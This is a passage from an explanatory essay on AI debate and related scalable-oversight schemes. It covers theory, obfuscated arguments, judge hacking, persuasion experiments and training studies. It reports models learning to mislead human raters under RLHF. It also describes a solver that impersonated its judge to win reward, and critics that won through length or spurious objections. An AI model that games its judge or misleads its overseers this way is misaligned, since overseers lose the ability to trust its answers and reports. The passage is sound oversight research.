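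Their remedy is to delay payment. Several copies of an AI system take turns adding information until none expects to gain by adding more, and the human then uses everything she has learned to estimate how much each contribution helped. If the first copy gives only the misleading fact, a second copy can supply the correction. If the judge's final credence is 20%, the first contribution earns −0.05 because it made the forecast worse, and the correction earns 0.09. The first copy would have done better to give both facts at once and earn 0.04. The calculation resembles Hanson's rule but uses the judge's final belief in place of the actual outcome.

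Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that in equilibrium the first copy gives information that no later copy would gain by adding to, and the others stay silent. That information need not be the best available. Suppose a correct argument has a misleading objection that is easy to make but takes a lot of work to answer. A copy can expect another to raise the objection and none to answer it, so it leaves the argument out. The researchers hope to prove, but have not yet proved, that the harm can't exceed the effort of defending the correct argument.

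## Debate before a judge

Hubinger's market making was an alternative to an older proposal, debate. The version that Irving and colleagues put forward in 2018 works as follows:

1. Two advocates, Alice and Bob, receive the same question. They are usually copies of one AI system.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
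5. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

After training, developers can ask the system for an answer without running a debate. It should have learned to give answers it could defend if challenged.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Alice and Bob follow a single line of argument instead of listing every advantage of both places. If each always picks the strongest reply available, how that line ends is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

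The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, an advocate who lies will usually lose to one who exposes the lie, and both do best by being honest. They may give the same answer, since the rules don't force either to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues did not claim to have proved the assumption for human judges, and said only experiments could settle it.

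### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A small example shows how a judge could settle a question that would take too long to work through. Alice claims there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, but there are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The judge can add and has time to check whether one number is prime, but not all 16, so Alice has to split her range in half and give a count for each half. Since her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob points to one that is. They repeat this with the half he chose until only one number is left, which the judge can check.

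| Alice's disputed claim | How she splits it | Bob's challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 7 primes from 1 to 16 | 4 from 1 to 8, and 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 3 primes from 9 to 16 | 1 from 9 to 12, and 2 from 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 2 primes from 13 to 16 | 1 from 13 to 14, and 1 from 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 1 prime from 15 to 16 | 15 is prime, and 16 is not | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. If Alice had said six, Bob would have had no false count to point to. Each split halves the range, so a dispute about the primes up to a million would need only about 20 splits.

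Irving and colleagues generalise this with a theorem. Their judge is a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If one advocate can give it a proof to check, it can solve those in NP. With two advocates who play optimally, it can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, so in theory a second advocate greatly extends what a limited judge can decide.

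### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob could expose Alice because he knew the true count in every range. In the theorem, the advocates are guaranteed such knowledge because they have unlimited computing power, which real AI systems don't have. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest advocate needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. But the advocates must write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

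Going back to splitting an argument into parts and examining only one of them would allow *obfuscated arguments*, which are false arguments whose flaw neither advocate can find with a feasible amount of computation. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after running debates between people.

The standard example is again about prime numbers. Let *x* be the product of two very large primes, and suppose Alice claims that *x* itself is prime. Both advocates can run a quick test that shows she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. One factor must lie below the square root of *x*. Alice divides the numbers up to there into four ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about exactly one range, but he doesn't know which, so he has a one in four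 chance of picking it. Alice then divides the range he picked into four more, and he has to guess again. The chance that he guesses right five times in a row is about one in a thousand, so he will almost certainly lose even though both advocates know he is right.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the *estimator*, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge. Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error.

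In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the four subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then rejects Alice's argument as a whole while giving each subclaim a 75% chance of being true. If Alice picks a range and says that 75% is too low, she gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 one time in four, so she can't expect to gain anything on average.

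Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't gain on average by disputing. His computing effort is guaranteed to be comparable to hers only if each round has few subclaims, because their bound on it grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim. Alice would therefore have to split her argument into a few large pieces at a time.

An honest Alice is also sure of winning, but only if she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims change the conclusion only slightly. For example, if two thirds of published studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to erase the majority. An argument with 100 steps that must all be correct is much more fragile. If one step is wrong and nobody knows which, every step looks 99% likely,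 but the argument certainly fails. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Three of the authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an early version of the main theorem.

### What the theorems assume about the judge

These theorems treat the judge as an oracle, whose answer to the last small question is correct by definition. Human judges make mistakes, and a debater who knows what a judge gets wrong can steer the debate towards it. Suppose a judge wrongly believes that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13) but is right about every other number up to 100. Alice claims there are 26 primes in that range, when there are 25, and she counts 91 as prime in every smaller range that contains it. Her counts for all other ranges are correct, so Bob can only challenge the ranges that contain 91, and the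 debate always ends at that number. The judge then wrongly rules for Alice every time, despite being right about 99% of the numbers.

Researchers call it *judge hacking* when an advocate wins by exploiting the judge's systematic errors rather than by being right. Occasional random errors do much less harm. If the judge instead erred at random on 1% of checks, Alice would win with her false count only 1% of the time.

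In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs is for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that work, for example by reporting false results. They assume that the people judging debates reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions those people will have to judge. Some errors are acceptable because they chose a setting where a few bad decisions can't do much damage and the developer keeps retraining the system.

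To limit systematic errors, Buhl and colleagues restrict the agent to empirical and conceptual questions about AI research and exclude value judgements. They also assume that the debate protocol defeats obfuscated arguments, and that the system doesn't hold back strong arguments during training to avoid having them reinforced. They don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind yet.

Their restriction would rule out many of the questions people most want to settle. Few people would expect judges to be free of systematic bias about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and an advocate could exploit such a bias without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a judge can verify the right claim and still accept an interpretation of the evidence that the advocate chose strategically.

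In 2018, Irving and colleagues warned that if one debater opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, the other may be unable to change the judge's mind. They thought that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities would limit what debate could achieve, but they did not know whether people reach that level.

### Experiments with hidden information

The judge in Irving and colleagues' own experiment was an image classifier, and the debate used no language. The classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. When the pixels were random, it was right 59.4% of the time. An honest advocate and a liar then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, and the classifier decided between their two digits. The honest advocate won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit at the start, but only 74.4% of the time when the liar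 could win with any wrong digit.

The first tests with written arguments and human judges were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories. Writers argued for the right answer and for a tempting wrong one, and chose quotations to support each. Online workers then had 90 seconds with the text to choose between the two answers. The quotations made the workers more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

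One possible reason was that the writers had not responded to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added counter-arguments, chose the better half of a pool of judges, and allowed up to five minutes for each judgement. Under the simpler of two payment schemes, judges chose the right answer 72.2% of the time with the arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8% without them. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit.

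*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used stories from the same collection but didn't let the judge read them. The advocates, most of them student debaters at New York University, could read the story and reveal short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question them, gave a credence after each round, and decided when to stop. A proper scoring rule rewarded honest credences, with a small penalty for each extra round.

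Judges were right after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which one advocate argues without an opponent. Nearly all judges started with a belief close to 50%, so a correct verdict usually meant that the judge's belief had moved towards the truth. Starting near 50% avoids much of the difficulty with priors, but it also means the experiment doesn't show whether debate can correct a judge with a firm false belief.

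When GPT-4 replaced the human advocates, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared: judges were 78% accurate with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated passages it had already shown, and it lied unconvincingly. Judges were more accurate when it argued alone for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), perhaps because its lies were easy to spot. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

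Michael and colleagues also reviewed the judges' mistakes. In 46% of the debates that misled the judge, the honest advocate had failed to use important evidence well. In 52% of the misleading consultancies, the judge had been unable to get the key evidence from a dishonest advocate. This suggested that more skilful advocates would make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested that prediction with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, again using stories hidden from the judge. For each turn, an advocate wrote up to 16 versions of its argument, and another model picked the one it rated most likely to convince a judge. That model had not seen the story, so it selected for persuasiveness without using the correct answer.

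More persuasive advocates led to more accurate verdicts in debate and less accurate ones in consultancy. Greater skill at winning helped debaters more when they argued for the right answer than for the wrong one. Consultants had no opponent to expose misleading arguments, and selecting for persuasiveness helped them most when they argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

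| Experiment | Judge | After debate | After consultancy | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | 72% | Not tested | 75% |
| Michael and colleagues, human advocates | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 advocates | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | Language model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

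The figures in the last column aren't directly comparable. Parrish and colleagues' judges had the story and the quotations, while Khan and colleagues' judges had only the question and the two possible answers. Debate may therefore have helped in the later experiments mainly by giving judges evidence they lacked. That would also explain why Parrish and colleagues' judges benefited from quotations but not from arguments.

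Genuine quotations also gave the honest side an advantage it won't always have. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that if the judge couldn't verify quotations, an advocate could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was correct. Arguments about future AI systems contain few statements a judge can verify so easily.

### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, separated the effect of hidden information from the effect of debate. They used nine sets of questions, with language models as the judges. For three of the sets, the advocates could read an article that the judge couldn't. For the others, which included mathematics, logic and science, everyone saw the same material.

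When judges could not see the article, every judge except the weakest was more accurate with debate than when answering alone, though giving them the article worked better still. When nothing was hidden, debate improved little or not at all on answering alone. It still beat consultancy, but consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to argue for a wrong answer half the time, because a judge who always agreed would be right only 50% of the time.

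Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where an advocate argued for the answer it would have chosen. On the text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, the advocate chose correctly 84% of the time, so the same gullible judge would now be right 84% of the time without being any better at judging. Letting the advocate choose its answer is closer to ordinary use of AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

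When the advocate argued alone, judges found its answer about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers but slightly worse at accepting right ones. Whether debate is preferable depends on how often the advocate is wrong and which mistake does more harm. In training, approving a wrong answer is particularly harmful because it teaches the system to repeat the error.

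More recent evidence suggests that debate can help people even without a hidden text. In a study by Carro and colleagues, human judges read debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments, and their accuracy rose by about 16 points. Consultancy did not help a similar group, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The advocates had no private document, but they still knew much more about these subjects than the judges did.

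### How much weaker the judge can be

People hope to use debate where the advocates are much more capable than the judge, so it matters how large that gap can be before debate stops helping. In Kenton and colleagues' tests with nothing hidden from the judge, the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and Gemini Pro 1.5, which also played the advocates, both did worse after a debate than on their own. GPT-3.5, which lies between them in ability, improved somewhat. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn anything useful from the debates, while Gemini Pro 1.5 had little to gain because it was no weaker than the advocates.

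That explanation is plausible but doesn't fit all the results. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's. The two models started with almost the same accuracy, so they had similar room to improve, and they judged debates between the same advocates. A judge's accuracy before a debate evidently doesn't determine how well it will use the arguments.

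More skilled advocates also helped less than Khan and colleagues' results had suggested. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger advocates made verdicts only slightly more accurate, and that choosing the most persuasive of four arguments made no clear difference.

There may be a limit to how strong a system debate can oversee. Joshua Engels and others compared debate with three other oversight games in 2025. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in skill, but every method became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports better results when the advocates cooperate to find what they disagree about, especially if the judge is much weaker than they are.

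### Whether the critic knows better

Elasky and colleagues tried to explain more precisely why debate sometimes works. One model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree. Neither model had to defend an answer it judged to be wrong. A weaker model, which saw the full problem and solution, then judged whether the solution was correct.

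The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score compared with hearing only the proposer. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 |
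| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |

The two small differences could easily be chance. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, but was still clear.

The judge benefited only where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better at this, or only marginally better, and a judge that defers to an equally accurate critic won't be right any more often than before. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain these results, because it was almost the same for the larger Qwen pair (8.5 points) and the gpt-oss pair (8.7 points), but only the Qwen judge benefited.

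The judge also had to check what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues reviewed cases where the judge reached the right verdict and recorded whether it had worked through the problem itself. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of these cases after hearing only the proposer, but in 31% after a debate. It tended to summarise the critic's objection as if it were testimony. In the three pairs that benefited from debate, the judge did its own checking in at least 91% of the debates reviewed.

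In those three pairs, the critic mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions. For example, it might point out an input on which a program would fail, and the judge could then try that input. On the programming problems, the researchers also gave the judge two independent proposers and no critic. This did not close the gap to debate, so the benefit didn't come simply from hearing more advocates.

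After hearing the critic, the judge scored within three points of the critic. In these cases, whether an argument persuaded the judge was about as reliable a sign that it was right as the critic's own assessment. That is useful if the critic is honest and accurate, as these critics generally were. It is less reassuring if the critic is trying to mislead, which these experiments did not reward anyone for doing.

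Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later replies left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the pairs that gained. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round and three. When the aim is to label an answer as right or wrong, a single independent critique may therefore substitute for a full debate while using much less compute.

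This seems to conflict with the theory, in which each further round brings the dispute closer to something the judge can check. But the experiments barely test that idea, because the judge reads the whole exchange instead of ruling on one final step, and the researchers prompted the advocates without training them to find that step. The theorems apply to advocates who already play the game nearly as well as possible. Training could make the later rounds more valuable, but it could also teach the advocates to exploit the judge.

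Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs of models, so the condition they found is a promising hypothesis, not an established rule. They recommend checking beforehand whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge will verify the critic's objections. The first check requires questions with known answers. Nobody knows the answer to a question like the Future Fund's, so using debate on it means assuming that a critic that spots errors in programs and puzzles will also spot them in arguments about the future of AI.

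## When style and training win the judge without better evidence

The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments were mostly honest, but an advocate may argue only to win. It can present the same evidence more impressively, and if it is a model in training, it can learn from thousands of verdicts what a particular judge misses. Both can be judge hacking.

### The same evidence with more rhetoric

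In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) staged debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers had been most inclined to blame. Both models had the same facts and were told not to invent any. Each gave an opening account of the case, an argument and a rebuttal.

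The researchers then used one of four techniques to rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal, and left the other side's text alone. They wrote two versions with each technique for the true accusation and two for the false one. Including one unaltered debate per story, there were 68 debates. Each of the 369 participants read one debate, without seeing the story, and said who they thought the culprit was. They earned $4.50, plus 50 cents if they were right.

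| Technique | What the researchers changed | Shift toward that side, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Moved earlier information to where it could frame the argument | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as false dilemmas | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | Wrote more, including one extra supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
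| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Together, the techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them. The side that spoke first won 67% of the time when it used a technique and 50% of the time when its opponent did, and the shift is about half of that 17-point gap. No single technique had a statistically significant effect, since only about 80 people judged each one. The four estimates are too close together to show that any technique works better than another. Making arguments longer had the largest estimated effect, but the longer arguments contained an extra reason, so that comparison isn't purely about style.

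Liu and colleagues first showed each rewritten debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict toward the rewritten side and none moved the other way. Otherwise, they generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore come from rhetoric that had already worked on a model judge, and ordinary jargon or padding would probably have a smaller effect. But an advocate can filter drafts in much the same way, as Khan and colleagues' debaters did.

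A more serious limitation is that the opponent's rebuttal was to the original argument, so the opponent couldn't point out the fallacy or ask what the jargon meant. The experiment shows that having an opponent is not enough to cancel the effect of rhetoric, but it didn't test an opponent who attacked the rhetoric.

The judges also found the cases very hard. They were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that accuser spoke second, which averages close to guessing. Liu and colleagues interpret the gap as a preference for the first speaker. They may be right, but each story kept the same speaking order in every version, and with only four stories, the suspects accused first may have looked guiltier.

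Few participants noticed the techniques. When the researchers asked afterwards, 30% could say which side had used one and 11% could say which technique it was. Those who identified the side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the technique may have protected them, but people who had already decided against a side may also have been quicker to call it biased. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This is also a correlation, but it would be easy to test whether telling judges to look for such evidence makes them more accurate.

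### Persuasive models and false claims

Liu and colleagues mostly changed how the advocate presented its arguments. In longer conversations, the amount of information seems to matter more than the presentation. In 2025 experiments on British political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues compared several ways to make a model more persuasive and used another model to check 466,769 of the resulting claims. Professional fact-checkers rated a sample of the claims, and their ratings agreed well with the model's.

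| Change to the model | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims that were accurate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking the reply that a trained scorer predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Training the model to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |

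The second and last rows come from open models, which the researchers could retrain. They estimated that training with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points. Tailoring the conversation to the individual, which many people had feared most, added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1.

The model moved people by 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as it could, and by 10.6 points when told to provide facts and evidence. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points. In those conditions, the models made 22 checkable claims per conversation and about 30% were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them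 inaccurate, across the experiments.

The evidence suggests that the models weren't persuading people by lying. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims didn't persuade better either, once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. The falsehoods look like a by-product of pushing a model to make more claims than it can reliably get right. The test with made-up information was weak, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

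Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, later repeated the main persuasion result. They used the same design with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and 60 of the issues on which people had been easiest to persuade. Opinions shifted by 12.6 points. The experiment measured attitudes, so we can't tell from it whether the newer model also became less accurate as it became more persuasive.

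In the 2026 contest between AI systems and human persuaders, also by Hackenburg and colleagues, some models made more accurate claims than the humans and others made far less accurate ones. Listeners could hardly tell the difference. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

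In the contest, the researchers tested the effect of volume directly by limiting the AI to the length and speed of human messages. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. But more claims don't guarantee more persuasion. Coaching led the debaters to make 54% more claims, and their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be chance.

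Being right still helps an advocate somewhat. In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), persuaders succeeded more often with true claims than with false ones. Among AI persuaders alone, the advantage fell just short of statistical significance. It was clearer among human persuaders, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that AI persuaders depend less on the truth.

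### How training finds a judge's errors

In all these experiments, a researcher chose the technique, but a model can also learn one during training without anyone knowing it exists. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge is frozen, meaning it doesn't learn during training, it makes the same mistake every time, and training keeps reinforcing whatever triggers the mistake.

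Suppose a judge approves 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, and each approval earns a reward of 1. A model that solves 60% of its problems earns 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 on average. Learning to solve 80% would raise this to 0.76, but might take a lot of training. Now suppose a certain kind of confident summary makes the judge approve 95% of solutions, right or wrong. A model that adds such a summary to every solution earns 0.95 on average without solving any more problems. Correct solutions then earn no more than wrong ones, so the model can become less accurate without losing reward.

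Wen, Zhong and colleagues found something similar with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a second model to imitate people's ratings, then uses that model's scores as the reward. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs. Forty-five people then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

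| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval, in points | Wrong answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

The answers were correct hardly more often than before training, but the models had learned to make wrong answers harder to catch. Their false arguments became more consistent and included more apparent evidence, and their faulty programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the few tests a person would think to run. People made more mistakes on the trained model's programs even though they spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the errors they missed.

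When Wen and colleagues also trained the models on the correct labels, accuracy improved, and wrong answers misled people much less often than after training on the imperfect reward. This suggests that errors in the reward caused most of the problem, and that reinforcement learning does not by itself teach a model to mislead. The models were small even for 2024, and judges with more time would presumably have caught more errors. But a more capable model might make errors that judges would miss even with more time.

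### Putting an opponent into training

Wen and colleagues' judges heard from only one side. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained one version of a small model to win debates and another to persuade a judge as a lone consultant. Both could read a story that the judge couldn't, as in the earlier experiments on debate. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had trained on human verdicts, partly because the original agreed with a consultant 72% of the time.

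Training made both the debaters and the consultants more persuasive. Debate training made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, while consultancy training made no clear difference to accuracy. The debaters quoted almost twice as much from the story after training. The consultants tended to quote less, and nearly everything they quoted in their second speech repeated quotes from their first.

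Arnesen and colleagues then showed the arguments to a second judge, an unmodified GPT-4o. Debaters' success rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned the peculiarities of the judge they trained against. Using a second judge is a useful check for judge hacking because it doesn't require knowing any correct answers. However, it will miss errors that the two judges share, and language models trained on similar data may share many.

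The judge was right 68% of the time after hearing one consultant, 75% after reading two consultants who argued for different answers without seeing each other's case, and 77% after a debate. Most of the benefit of debate therefore came from having both cases to compare, and surprisingly little came from the opponent's replies.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the Google DeepMind study from August 2026, came closer to how developers might use debate. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI model supplies the feedback. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the intended task, and hacking a judge is one form of it.

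The training worked as follows:

1. Alice solves a competition mathematics problem.
2. Bob, another copy of the same model, reads her solution and criticises it.
3. A weaker, frozen model reads both and decides eight times whether her final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of the eight verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the rest.
5. Training updates the shared model from both roles.

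In the baseline, Alice faced the judge alone. The model used for Alice and Bob was in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly.

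| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge, Alice alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge, with Bob | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the weaker judge and the correct answers. That is only 2 points, based on three training runs without Bob, four with him and one on the correct answers. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

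The results after the peak matter more. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the truth. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers who have no correct answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much safer for them than one they have to stop at the right moment.

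The transcripts show how Alice fooled the judge when she was alone. Her solutions began to include text that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of them did this 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Such tricks also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the data, the run that used correct answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones, while the judge's rewards showed a smaller gap. The researchers suggest that a judge's blind spot may be much the same from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skills are specific to certain kinds of problem. If so, training on a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could affect how a model behaves on many others.

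### The critic that won by writing more

Bob could hack the judge too. In early runs with no length limit, his critiques kept getting longer and he won on almost every problem, apparently because the judge treated length as a sign of quality. Alice's accuracy collapsed in these runs, according to the researchers' post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

They fixed this by penalising critiques above a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, but did not limit Bob's private thinking. All three limits worked, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. A limit also has a drawback, since some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge by default unless developers restrict the players in some way.

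Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes, while she has to prepare for any criticism he might choose. This doesn't worry the researchers much. They keep only Alice's first answer after training, so they don't mind if Bob exaggerates as long as he makes her more careful. They compare him to a defence lawyer, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty.

He only partly filled that role. He found real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems and relied on emphatic language. His standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Later he rarely conceded anything, because he earned a reward only when the judge rejected Alice. Making the instructions openly adversarial did not change what he learned.

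### Why accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

A similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues had a less reassuring result. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they too trained models on mathematics problems with a weaker judge, and the solver's accuracy rose. But their critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the hacking got worse during training.

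Those two results are compatible because the solver learns from the difference in reward between correct and wrong solutions. In the following invented figures, 80% of solutions are correct.

| | Before the critic learns to hack | Critic often wins unfairly | Critic wins almost always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions approved | 80% | 30% | 1% |
| Wrong solutions approved | 40% | 10% | 1% |
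| Verdicts that are right | 76% | 42% | 21% |
| Extra reward for being correct | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |

In the middle column, the judge is wrong more often than right, but the solver can keep improving because a correct solution still earns three times as much as a wrong one. In the last column, nothing the solver does makes any difference, which may be what happened when DeepMind's critic had no word limit. A solver that hacks the judge does a different kind of damage because it is rewarded directly for wrong answers.

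The DeepMind researchers point to several differences between the experiments. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, and their model could already solve most of them and judge the solutions well. They limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens, which the DeepMind researchers think was meant to leave room for improvement. DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models, and updated all of the model's parameters. Another plausible explanation is that a critic facing mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find and can win only by inventing some. DeepMind's length penalty may also have mattered. Nobody has yet tested these differences one at a time, and this comparison comes from one of the two groups.

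Which result is worse depends on what people want from the debate. Developers who keep only the solver may be able to tolerate an unfair critic, but a funder who reads a debate about AI risk to decide what to believe can't, because the funder relies on the verdict.

### When an opponent corrects rhetoric

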